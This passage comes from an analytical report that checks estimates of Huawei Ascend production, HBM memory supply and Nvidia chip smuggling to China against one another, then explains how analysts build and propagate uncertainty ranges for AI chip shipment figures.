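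It is less clear which chips the Commerce Department's figure covers. Epoch AI suggests that it may include only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. This seems less likely, because 200,000 910Cs need 1.6 million stacks of HBM, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, had barely begun to produce any. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month were for HBM at the end of 2025. Kessler more likely meant chips with Chinese dies and foreign memory, if he was excluding anything at all.

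That reading would explain the gap only if few dies came from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. But SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That total is over seven times the Commerce figure, so comparing only domestic dies widens the gap.

Wafer calculations support SemiAnalysis's estimate of what SMIC could have made. Each of the 910C's two dies measures about 665 square millimetres, so the usual approximation gives 77 dies per wafer. If 40% of them work, the yield reported by the *Financial Times*, 200,000 910Cs need about 13,000 wafers, or 1,100 per month over a year. SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025.

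This does not show how many Ascend dies SMIC made, because SMIC also used that capacity for phone chips, which are smaller and easier to produce. SemiAnalysis also overstates how many Ascend dies 20,000 wafers per month would provide. It claims "millions" per month, but that many wafers hold only 1.5 million dies, of which about 600,000 would work at a 40% yield.

### The scarcest input

Huawei needs both dies and memory for every chip, so whichever runs out first limits its output:

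chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Huawei got most of them by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The paper also reports that Huawei had access to 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

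The number of dies is plausible given what Huawei reportedly paid. At 77 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies require at least 38,000 wafers, so Huawei would have paid no more than about $13,000 for each. That is believable for a 7-nanometre wafer, since TSMC charges around $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one. There is also physical evidence that TSMC made the dies. According to Patel and colleagues, every 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had acquired by April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

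The stockpile of 13 million memory stacks was enough for every TSMC die. A 910B takes only four stacks, so the 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs that the dies allow need 11.6 million stacks in total, leaving 1.4 million over. The 1.6 million chips that the memory allows are fewer than the 1.85 million that the dies allow because the two totals assume different mixes of chips, not because memory was scarcer.

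Memory limits Huawei's output only if SMIC's dies are included. A million 910Cs and half a million 910Bs from SMIC would need another 10 million memory stacks, far more than Huawei had. SemiAnalysis's conclusion that memory was the bottleneck therefore depends on its estimate of SMIC's output, and that estimate is inconsistent. In the same article, SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei could make 1.175 million chips in 2025 if memory were plentiful, although the SMIC dies alone would have been enough for almost 1.5 million.

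### Does the memory add up?

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's own chip counts provide a check on this forecast. It estimated 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024, of which about 50,000 were 910Cs, and projected 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs for 2025.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stockpile | 13.0 million |
| In chips shipped in 2024 | 2.2 million |
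| In chips shipped in 2025 | 5.8 million |
| Not in any counted chip | 4.9 million |

The missing 4.9 million stacks would be enough for about 600,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei still had them, memory cannot have limited its output in 2025.

Some of the stacks were probably lost in packaging. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. At that yield, Huawei would have scrapped about 2 million stacks to produce the chips in SemiAnalysis's count. SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks covers all of China, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, which leaves 2.6 million for other Chinese companies. These two assumptions account for 4.6 million of the 4.9 million stacks, and the remainder would make only about 30,000 910Cs.

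The figures agree with SemiAnalysis's claim that the stockpile was nearly exhausted only for certain values of the yield and Huawei's share, and nobody outside the supply chain can check either percentage. If both were 90%, Huawei would instead have entered 2026 with enough memory for about 300,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI reaches a similar number, 280,000, with 80% for both, but it subtracts only the memory used in chips made in late 2024 and 2025, which it estimates at 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. Including losses, those chips used 7.6 million of Huawei's 10.4 million memory stacks. Epoch AI describes the stockpile as memory bought in the last few months of 2024, so chips made earlier that year could not have used it.

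SemiAnalysis's description is less clear about the dates. It reports that Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million HBM stacks, of which 7 million arrived in the month between the US announcing controls on 2 December 2024 and enforcing them. The other 4.4 million could have arrived early enough to go into many of the 910Bs sold that year. The 7 million stacks that arrived in that month help explain why so much of the world's HBM had no identified user in late 2024.

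Smuggling may have added more HBM after the controls began. Patel and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the distributor CoAsia supplied Samsung's HBM to Faraday, a chip-design company, which had it packaged with a cheap logic die. The finished packages were legal to export, and Chinese buyers could remove the memory. Epoch AI estimates the quantity by treating unusual growth in the two companies' revenue as sales of smuggled HBM and dividing by $15 per gigabyte. The result is enough memory for roughly 150,000 910Cs in 2025, but Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative". The method would count revenue growth from any other cause as smuggled memory.

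### Epoch AI's choice of 800,000

For 2025, Epoch AI settled on about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It stayed close to SemiAnalysis's figures because, it says, SemiAnalysis knows the semiconductor industry well and explains its estimate in far more detail than the other analysts, whose numbers appear only in press reports. Epoch AI converts the chips to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000.

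SemiAnalysis's estimate deserves more weight because it is detailed enough for other people to check its steps. That detail is a weaker reason to give the alternatives almost no weight, since Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was also detailed and was 79% too high. SemiAnalysis published its figure in September, so part of it was a forecast. Its memory figures also agree with its chip count only under particular assumptions about yield and Huawei's share.

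The interval is so narrow that it implies an estimate from Bernstein, an established research firm, is very unlikely. Bernstein's 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs come to about 390,000 H100e, or about 425,000 using the highest published rating for the 910B. Bernstein's total number of chips is only 13% lower than Epoch AI's, so most of the difference in computing power comes from the split between the two models.

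Epoch AI's interval for 2025 is also narrower than its interval for 2024, at about 16% either side of the estimate compared with roughly 30% (130,000 to 240,000 H100e), even though analysts agree less about 2025. For 2024, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated 450,000 910Bs, and the Chinese news outlet 36kr reported about 400,000. The 2025 interval is probably narrower because the speed of the 910C is less uncertain than that of the 910B, which dominated in 2024. If so, the intervals depend heavily on published chip ratings and allow too little for errors in the chip counts.

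Past revisions also support a wider interval. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put Huawei's reported 2024 production at 200,000 910Bs, the same number as the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI now uses 400,000. A range of 350,000 to 650,000 H100e for 2025 would include the estimate from Bernstein's mix, the maximum from Bloomberg's die count, and SemiAnalysis's projection. It would still exclude the Commerce Department's figure, but that exclusion is reasonable if the figure left out TSMC's dies.

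IDC's count is the best later evidence on 2025. Its Huawei figure differs from SemiAnalysis's by less than 1%, but the two may not cover the same chips. IDC's figure for Cambricon, 116,000, is close to the 117,436 units that Cambricon reported selling. However, IDC counts about 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China in 2025, far too many to be H20s and smuggled chips alone. Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter when the US stopped their export, equal to about 350,000 to 460,000 chips. IDC probably includes cheaper cards, and its Huawei figure may likewise include Ascends less powerful than the 910B. IDC also doesn't split its figures by model, so its count does little to confirm the computing power.

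DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, well below IDC's 1.65 million. If Huawei shipped half of those, its total was about 450,000. If it shipped 800,000, all the other Chinese companies together shipped only about 100,000 high-end chips, fewer than Cambricon alone sold. The gap between the two estimates may come from how DIGITIMES defines high-end, but its forecast is still a reason to treat 800,000 as uncertain.

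### Huawei in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 differ even more than the estimates for 2025:

| Estimator | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs from Chinese memory |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| DIGITIMES | over 1.06 million chips |
| Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million chips |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e |
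| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 155,000–400,000 H100e |

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall sharply because Huawei would have to rely on CXMT for HBM, and SemiAnalysis thought CXMT could make only about 2 million stacks. Huawei responded by changing its chips. The new Ascend 950PR uses slower memory that probably isn't HBM, and the 950DT uses four HBM stacks instead of eight. A production limit calculated from HBM supply therefore applies only while Huawei keeps the same chip design.

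Epoch AI reaches its estimate of 1.5 million chips by adding up the assumed output for each source of memory: 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with memory from the stockpile, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. It notes that the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship. This is limited support, because half of the estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, is also a Huawei plan, reported by Tom's Hardware.

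The dies are a bigger problem. All three models contain two, so 1.5 million chips need 3 million dies, almost twice the maximum of 1.6 million in Bloomberg's report, which would be enough for only 800,000 chips. The 950's dies, at about 400 square millimetres each, are much smaller than the 910C's, so SMIC can fit more on a wafer, and Huawei may have raised its plans since September 2025. But anyone using the 1.5 million figure should explain where the additional dies came from.

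The estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM is also very sensitive to timing. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to about 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These sensible choices reduce its estimate of Ascends with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million to 240,000. The higher figure comes from applying the year-end rate to the whole of 2026.

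Even if Huawei ships 1.5 million chips, the total computing power it ships will grow more slowly than the number of chips. A 950 is rated at about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is lower than a 910C's rating. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips rises by 88% from 2025 and their total computing power by 66%.

Huawei's recent statements do not establish how many chips it makes. At its Connect conference in September 2026, the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its chairman, Eric Xu, also claimed that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). That would not take many chips, since Nvidia sold Chinese customers at most about 40,000 H200s in the quarter to July 2026.

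### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Nvidia's sales already include the chips that are smuggled to China, so adding them to an estimate of world shipments would count them twice. Smuggled chips do add to estimates of China's computing power and reduce the amount that belongs to owners elsewhere. Epoch AI assumes that none were diverted from CoreWeave, xAI or the largest cloud companies, so it subtracts them from its "other" category.

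In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They cite China's long history of obtaining restricted American technology and the high demand for Nvidia's chips, but these facts make smuggling likely without showing its scale.

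To estimate the scale of smuggling, Grunewald and Fist used press investigations and online advertisements. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers can advertise the same servers, and the total measures stock on one date rather than the number of chips smuggled in a year.

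The press investigations give firmer but much smaller numbers. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks handled at least 16,000 chips. The rest of the 140,000 estimate depends on how many smugglers had not been found. Grunewald and Fist modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and through front cloud companies that buy larger quantities directly.

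Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two separate estimates, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

The first estimate starts with court cases and press reports of about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers sent to China, although it also alleges that most of the servers were diverted there. If only the $510 million of servers arrived, this case would account for about 29,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

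The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, but allows that none of them may have gone to China.

Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling has come to light. Suppose that three-quarters of Supermicro's chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of those in the smaller cases went to China. After a 20% reduction for inaccurate allegations, about 150,000 H100e remain. The total then depends almost entirely on the detection rate:

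| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

These are roughly the rates that Epoch AI considers, with a middle value of 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. The middle value draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many other illicit trades, since catching one smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. Large schemes are also more likely to attract attention, so investigators may have found a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers, which would put the total in the lower part of the range.

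For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year. It assumes a seller handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a range it took from Grunewald and Fist.

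The volume per seller is the most uncertain part, because a few very large sellers can account for most of the total. If 75 sellers handled 1,600 chips each, near the middle of the range, they would have sold 120,000. But a distribution with that range has an average of about 2,700 chips per seller, which would bring the total to about 200,000. Epoch AI also adds chips that buyers imported without a reseller. It estimates that resellers handled 82% of the total, with a range of 57 to 96%.

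The estimate based on diverted chips has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate based on resale is higher, with a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI states that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000, which is too confident because its own analysis of diverted chips gives at least a 5% chance that the total was below 180,000.

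Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, has also made an estimate, which Epoch AI compares with its own and with the CNAS figure:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

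The similar results are weak confirmation, because the three estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused several of CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

The mix of chips adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, based on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases and on a *Financial Times* investigation that found the B200 widely available in China. With that mix, its estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for the year equals 480,000 H100e. If all the chips had been H100s, the total would be 280,000 H100e.

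## How the uncertainty ranges are built

Epoch AI estimates that roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of computing power was smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, so the top of the range is more than five times the bottom. It estimates that CoreWeave owned 507,000 to 534,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, a spread of about 5%. Much of the difference is due to evidence, because CoreWeave, unlike smugglers, publishes figures. The width of a range also depends on the estimator's choices, and CoreWeave's range is narrow partly because Epoch AI treated some things as certain.

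### From price reports to a distribution

A range usually starts with a few price reports that disagree. The estimator picks a low and a high price, decides how likely the true price is to fall between them, and chooses a probability distribution. These choices depend heavily on judgement. An early estimate by Epoch AI put the H100 at $20,000 to $40,000 in 2023 and 2024. Its current range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000. Both ranges have a geometric mean of about $28,300, so Epoch AI's central price for 2024 hardly changed, but it became much more confident in that price.

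Three probability distributions are common. A uniform distribution makes every price between two limits equally likely and rules out all others. A triangular distribution also has firm limits, but its probability peaks at a most likely value. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit and is symmetrical in ratios, so the price is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

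The table shows each shape applied to AMD's MI325X, for which Epoch AI's price range is $10,000 to $20,000. Those prices are absolute limits in the uniform and triangular rows, and the ends of a 90% interval in the lognormal row.

| Shape | Median price | 90% interval | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $15,000 | $10,500–19,500 | 51,000–95,000 |
| Triangular, peak at $15,000 | $15,000 | $11,600–18,400 | 54,000–86,000 |
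| Lognormal | $14,100 | $10,000–20,000 | 50,000–100,000 |

The distribution's shape changes the median by 6% here, and by less than 1% for the H100's narrower range. It matters far more when the range is wide. The smuggling estimate used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. A lognormal distribution with that 90% interval has a median of about 1,600, while a uniform distribution over the same range has a median of 6,100.

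A lognormal distribution suits prices because they cannot fall below zero and because price reports tend to be wrong by a percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount. It is also convenient, since dividing a fixed revenue by a lognormal price gives a lognormal number of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI switched its AMD prices from uniform to lognormal and its TPU prices from normal to lognormal, and reported only a minor effect on its medians and intervals. (Its methodology still describes the AMD prices as uniform.) Epoch AI explained that it switched because the price of a given amount of computing power changes exponentially over time. That is a reason to expect steady percentage changes from year to year, but it is little evidence for the shape of the uncertainty in a single year.

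Lognormal distributions work less well for shares, which cannot exceed 100%. For the share of Meta's computing power that its AI laboratory uses, Epoch AI chose a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 33 to 80%. About 2% of draws would be above 90%, so Epoch AI cuts the distribution off there.

Treating percentiles as absolute limits makes a range too narrow. Epoch AI lists $17,000 and $22,000 as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the price of a 3-nanometre wafer, with a median of $20,000. If a modeller used those two prices as the minimum and maximum of a triangular distribution that peaks at $20,000, the 90% interval would run from $17,900 to $21,300, about a third narrower than intended.

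### Converting one interval into another

Sources also state their ranges at different levels of confidence. Epoch AI's data-centre estimates generally have an 80% interval of "1.5 times either way". For the roughly 320,000 Trainium2s at Amazon's Mississippi site, the interval is 213,000 to 480,000. Epoch AI had to widen this interval to use the estimate alongside 90% intervals.

The conversion relies on the shape of the normal distribution, in which 80% of the probability lies within 1.282 standard deviations of the middle and 90% lies within 1.645. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normal, so the ratio of those two numbers becomes a power:

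90% factor = 80% factor^(1.645 ÷ 1.282) = 1.5^1.283 = 1.68

Dividing and multiplying 320,000 by 1.68 gives a range of about 190,000 to 540,000 chips. The upper end is 60,000 chips higher than in the original range, although the evidence is the same. Labelling the original range a 90% interval would overstate the estimate's precision.

The same method shows that the GB200 price range in Epoch AI's model is too narrow by Epoch AI's own reasoning. Epoch AI said that $35,000 to $40,000 would be a reasonable 50% interval. A 50% interval extends only 0.674 standard deviations either way, so the matching 90% interval is about $31,800 to $44,000, but the model uses $33,000 to $42,000. A wider price range would also have allowed for more Blackwells, bringing the top of the model's range for Blackwells closer to Nvidia's own count.

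### Dividing revenue by an uncertain price

Once the inputs have ranges, the estimator has to work out the range of the result, which statisticians call propagating the uncertainty. As a simplified example, suppose Nvidia's revenue from the Hopper generation was exactly $126 billion, Epoch AI's figure, and the average price over the whole period was between $25,000 and $32,000. Nvidia would have sold 3.9 million chips at $32,000 each, or 5.0 million at $25,000. The midpoint is about 4.5 million, with an uncertainty of 13% either way.

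The revenue is not exact, because Epoch AI had to estimate Hopper's share of Nvidia's sales. Suppose that adds an uncertainty of 10%. Combining the worst cases would give a range of 3.6 to 5.5 million, but that is too wide for a 90% interval, because it is unlikely that both errors are large and push the count in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

combined uncertainty ≈ √(13² + 10²) ≈ 16%

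The range is then about 3.8 to 5.2 million, only slightly wider than the range from price alone, because price is the larger source of uncertainty. Better evidence on prices would therefore narrow this range more than better evidence on revenue. Halving the uncertainty in price would reduce the total uncertainty from 16% to 12%, while halving the uncertainty in revenue share would reduce it to 14%.

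Epoch AI's published ranges have a similar make-up. For the first quarter of 2024, it estimated sales of 551,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval from 467,000 to 647,000, or almost 18% either way. Its price range for that year alone would give a range of 13% either way. If the errors are independent, the other inputs together contribute about 12%.

Epoch AI used the same kind of calculation to estimate the GB300's price. It assumed a premium of 10 to 20% over the GB200, treated that premium as independent of the GB200's price, and got a range of $38,000 to $49,000. Combining the low price with the low premium and the high price with the high premium would have given a wider range of $36,300 to $50,400.

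### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula above works for two or three inputs that are multiplied or divided. Shipment models have dozens of inputs, some of which are added and some of which have oddly shaped probability distributions. Estimators therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the formula with repeated random trials.

In each trial, the computer draws one value for every uncertain input. For Hopper sales in one quarter, it might draw a price of $29,400, a Hopper share of 83%, and a 97% share of compute revenue from hardware. It then calculates the number of chips from those values. After 10,000 trials, it sorts the results. The middle result is the median, and the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval. With only the two Hopper inputs from the hand calculation, a simulation would give the same range of 3.8 to 5.2 million.

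The results differ slightly each time the simulation runs. This is probably why Epoch AI reports the interval for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e in one place and 1.24 to 2.17 million in another. More trials would reduce this variation but would not correct errors in the inputs.

The medians of an estimate's components also don't always add up to the median of the total. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, starts with 554,000 H100e that it treats as certainly running at the end of 2025. It adds about 61,000 at other sites and gives a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster of 278,000 was already running too. The median for that cluster is zero, because it was probably not running at all, so the medians add up to 615,000. But the median of the whole simulation is 635,000, because the second cluster can only raise the total.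 The interval, 587,000 to 787,000, is lopsided for the same reason.

### Errors that move together

The calculations so far treat the errors as independent, which is often the most doubtful assumption in a shipment model. Suppose an analyst estimates sales in four equal quarters, each with an uncertainty of 20%. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the uncertainty of the annual total is only 10%. If all four quarters share the same error, nothing cancels out and the total is uncertain by 20%. For cases in between, where the correlation between any two quarters is ρ:

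annual uncertainty = 20% × √((1 + 3ρ) ÷ 4)

A correlation of 0.5 gives about 16%, which is closer to the shared case than to the independent one.

Price errors are mostly shared across quarters. If an analyst mistook a server price for a chip price, every quarter that uses that price would be affected. Epoch AI has one Hopper price range for each year, based on the same few reports, so an error in the first quarter of 2024 would very probably also affect the fourth. Some of the error may also carry over between years, because Epoch AI raised the ranges for both 2024 and 2025 to allow for server revenue. Its written methodology does not specify whether each trial uses one price error for the whole year or draws a new one every quarter.

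The difference is large. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 in both ways.

| Chips, outside China | Sum of medians | If quarterly errors are independent | If they are fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2024 | 2.67 million | 2.47–2.91 million | 2.28–3.14 million |
| H100 and H200, to October 2025 | 4.31 million | 4.08–4.57 million | 3.64–5.09 million |
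| B200 and B300, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 2.39–2.71 million | 2.17–2.97 million |

Nvidia's count of 4 million Hoppers is slightly below the independent range but well inside the shared one. The shared range is more reasonable for Hoppers because price is the largest source of error. For Blackwell, Epoch AI based the GB300's price on the GB200's, so the errors for the two chips should also be correlated. Even so, the upper end of the shared range for Blackwell is just below Nvidia's count of 3 million.

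Epoch AI lists 125,000 to 175,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs for every quarter of 2025, which looks like an annual range of 500,000 to 700,000 divided by four. Treating those quarters as independent would give an annual range of about 550,000 to 650,000, half the original width. Epoch AI describes its Huawei unit ranges as "relatively unprincipled" and advises against taking them too literally.

Some quarterly errors cancel out over a year. AMD said that its Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, so if Epoch AI assigned too much of that revenue to the first quarter, it assigned too little to the others. This makes the quarterly errors negatively correlated and the annual total more reliable than any quarter's figure. Epoch AI likewise has more confidence in its annual totals for memory supply than in its quarterly figures.

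Epoch AI treats some errors as correlated and others as independent. In its estimate of Anthropic's computing power, it gives the errors in reported cloud spending for 2024 and 2025 a correlation of 0.5. That makes sense because The Information reported both numbers and may have used the same definition of spending for each. But Epoch AI draws Google's stocks of Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, which it calls a simplification. An error about Google's total budget would push both stocks in the same direction, while an error about how Google divided the budget would push them in opposite directions. The combined stock is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e if the errors are independent, and would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million if they were perfectly positively correlated.

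Epoch AI samples every input independently when it estimates the share of the world's chip components that each designer uses. Chips still share some error, because each trial uses a single memory price per gigabyte for many of them. The independence is less convincing between inputs with a common cause. For example, if TSMC improved its manufacturing faster than Epoch AI expects, the yield estimates for several chips would probably all be too low.

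Shared errors affect growth rates much less. If all of Epoch AI's Nvidia prices are 10% too high, its counts are too low in every year, but the growth between years is correct. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It calculated this interval from how closely the quarterly estimates follow a steady trend, so the interval does not include the uncertainty of those estimates. An error concentrated in one period does distort growth. The data behind the 3.3-fold estimate included two million Trainium2s in 2025, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI now estimates, which made growth look slightly faster.

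### Shares that must add up to 100%

Revenue or production shares have to add up to 100%. If an analyst draws each chip's share independently, the total in one trial might be 110%. Epoch AI corrects this for Google's TPUs by normalizing the shares, or dividing each one by their total. Draws of 60, 30 and 20% become 54.5, 27.3 and 18.2%.

Normalizing changes the ranges that the analyst entered. Suppose one chip has a share of 80% and another has 20%, and the analyst gives each an uncertainty of 20% of its value. Before normalization, the larger share ranges from about 67 to 96%. Afterwards it ranges from only 76 to 84%, an uncertainty of about 5% of its value, because a high draw for the larger share also raises the total it is divided by. The smaller share keeps almost its full range, from 16 to 24%. To avoid this narrowing, the analyst can choose a range for one share and give the remainder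 to the other.

Epoch AI's TPU estimates for the third quarter of 2025 follow a similar pattern. The range for the v6e, the main model, is 563,000 to 921,000 chips around a median of 729,000. The v7 was just entering production, and its range of 24,000 to 78,000 is far wider relative to its median of 51,000. More v7s would mean fewer v6es for the same money, so the two errors partly offset each other in Google's total spending. But an error in Broadcom's revenue or margin shifts both counts in the same direction, so a reader cannot reconstruct the range of the total from the two published ranges.

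### When the meaning of a figure is uncertain

A simulation can include uncertainty about what a figure means as well as about its size. OpenAI disclosed that it used an estimated 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. It didn't specify whether this was the power of the computing equipment alone or of entire facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a facility uses 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the equipment inside it, so the figure implies fewer chips if it covers entire facilities.

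Epoch AI handles this with a mixture distribution. In 90% of the trials it treats the figure as equipment power, with a small error, and in the other 10% it divides the figure by a facility factor. The 90% interval for the resulting adjustment is 0.73 to 1.05. Because this interval leaves out the lowest 5% of results, its lower end falls in the middle of the 10% of trials that use the facility reading. The lower end therefore depends heavily on that 10% probability, which Epoch AI chose by judgement. With a probability of 4%, the lower end would have been about 0.93.

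One reason it gives for preferring the equipment reading is that the alternative leads to a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100e. But the total is that low only if the facility factor is near the top of its range. With a mid-range factor of 1.37, its main estimate of 1.74 million H100e would fall to about 1.3 million, which is less surprising. The equipment reading is still more likely, because technology companies usually quote power that way, but a 90% probability may be slightly too high.

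Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. OpenAI appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so each could be off by up to 50 megawatts. Epoch AI uses a triangular distribution for this error because it considers the extremes less likely. A uniform distribution would be more natural, since nothing about rounding makes a true value of 1.90 gigawatts more likely than 1.94. The choice hardly matters for 2025, but for the 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, a uniform distribution would widen the 90% range from ±17% to ±22%.

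Mixtures are appropriate when a question has a true answer that the estimator does not know, such as what OpenAI meant, but not when people disagree about what to count. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computing power that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and whether to include it in OpenAI's total is a matter of definition. Epoch AI leaves it out and explains the choice, which is more useful than a wider interval that mixes the two definitions. Similarly, averaging a count of 6 million Blackwell dies with a count of 3 million packages would give a number that is wrong under both definitions.

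The structure of the model is another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI built a second model for OpenAI, based on cloud spending instead of electrical power. For the end of 2025, the two medians are 1.64 and 1.74 million H100e, only 6% apart. For the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 H100e, compared with 384,000 from the power model. The power model's 90% interval for 2024 looks too narrow, because it ends at 485,000, below the spending model's estimate. Epoch AI calls the models reasonably consistent because the spending model's interval is wide.

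### What CoreWeave's range leaves out

Epoch AI's range of 507,000 to 534,000 for CoreWeave comes mainly from varying Nvidia's sales of each chip, the delay between purchase and installation, and the power that Blackwells need. Almost half of the fleet was in place by the end of 2024, when CoreWeave disclosed its total, so a fairly narrow range is justified for that part.

The estimate for 2025 depends on assumptions that the simulation holds fixed, including that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. With that mix, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave installed 237,000 to 258,000 GPUs during the year, which used 490 megawatts. If CoreWeave installed only Blackwells, with the power divided equally between B200s and B300s, 490 megawatts would power about 226,000 GPUs. If a third of the power went to Hoppers, the number would be about 262,000. Both results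 are outside the estimated range, and both mixes are plausible for a single company.

Epoch AI also fixes the power of each Hopper at 1,472 watts and assumes that CoreWeave's megawatts exclude cooling. The evidence for these two assumptions is better. A bigger problem is the number of chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. This is either 79,000 or about 32,000, depending on how one reads Epoch AI's method, and the gap of 47,000 is larger than the width of the published range.

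The range fairly describes the error if all the fixed assumptions are true, but it is too narrow for CoreWeave's actual fleet. An analyst could improve it by changing the chip mix, for example by letting the Hopper share of new power vary from zero to a third.

### How often the ranges contain the truth

A person is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. People who estimate ranges by judgement often fall far short of this. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns by financial executives and found that their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the forecast errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the intervals would have needed to be almost three times as wide to contain 80% of the returns.

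That result does not carry over directly to chip shipments, because stock returns are very hard to predict, while most shipment estimates describe past sales and start from audited revenue. But the ranges for prices, revenue shares and detection rates are still judgements, and if they are too narrow, the simulation's output range will be too narrow as well.

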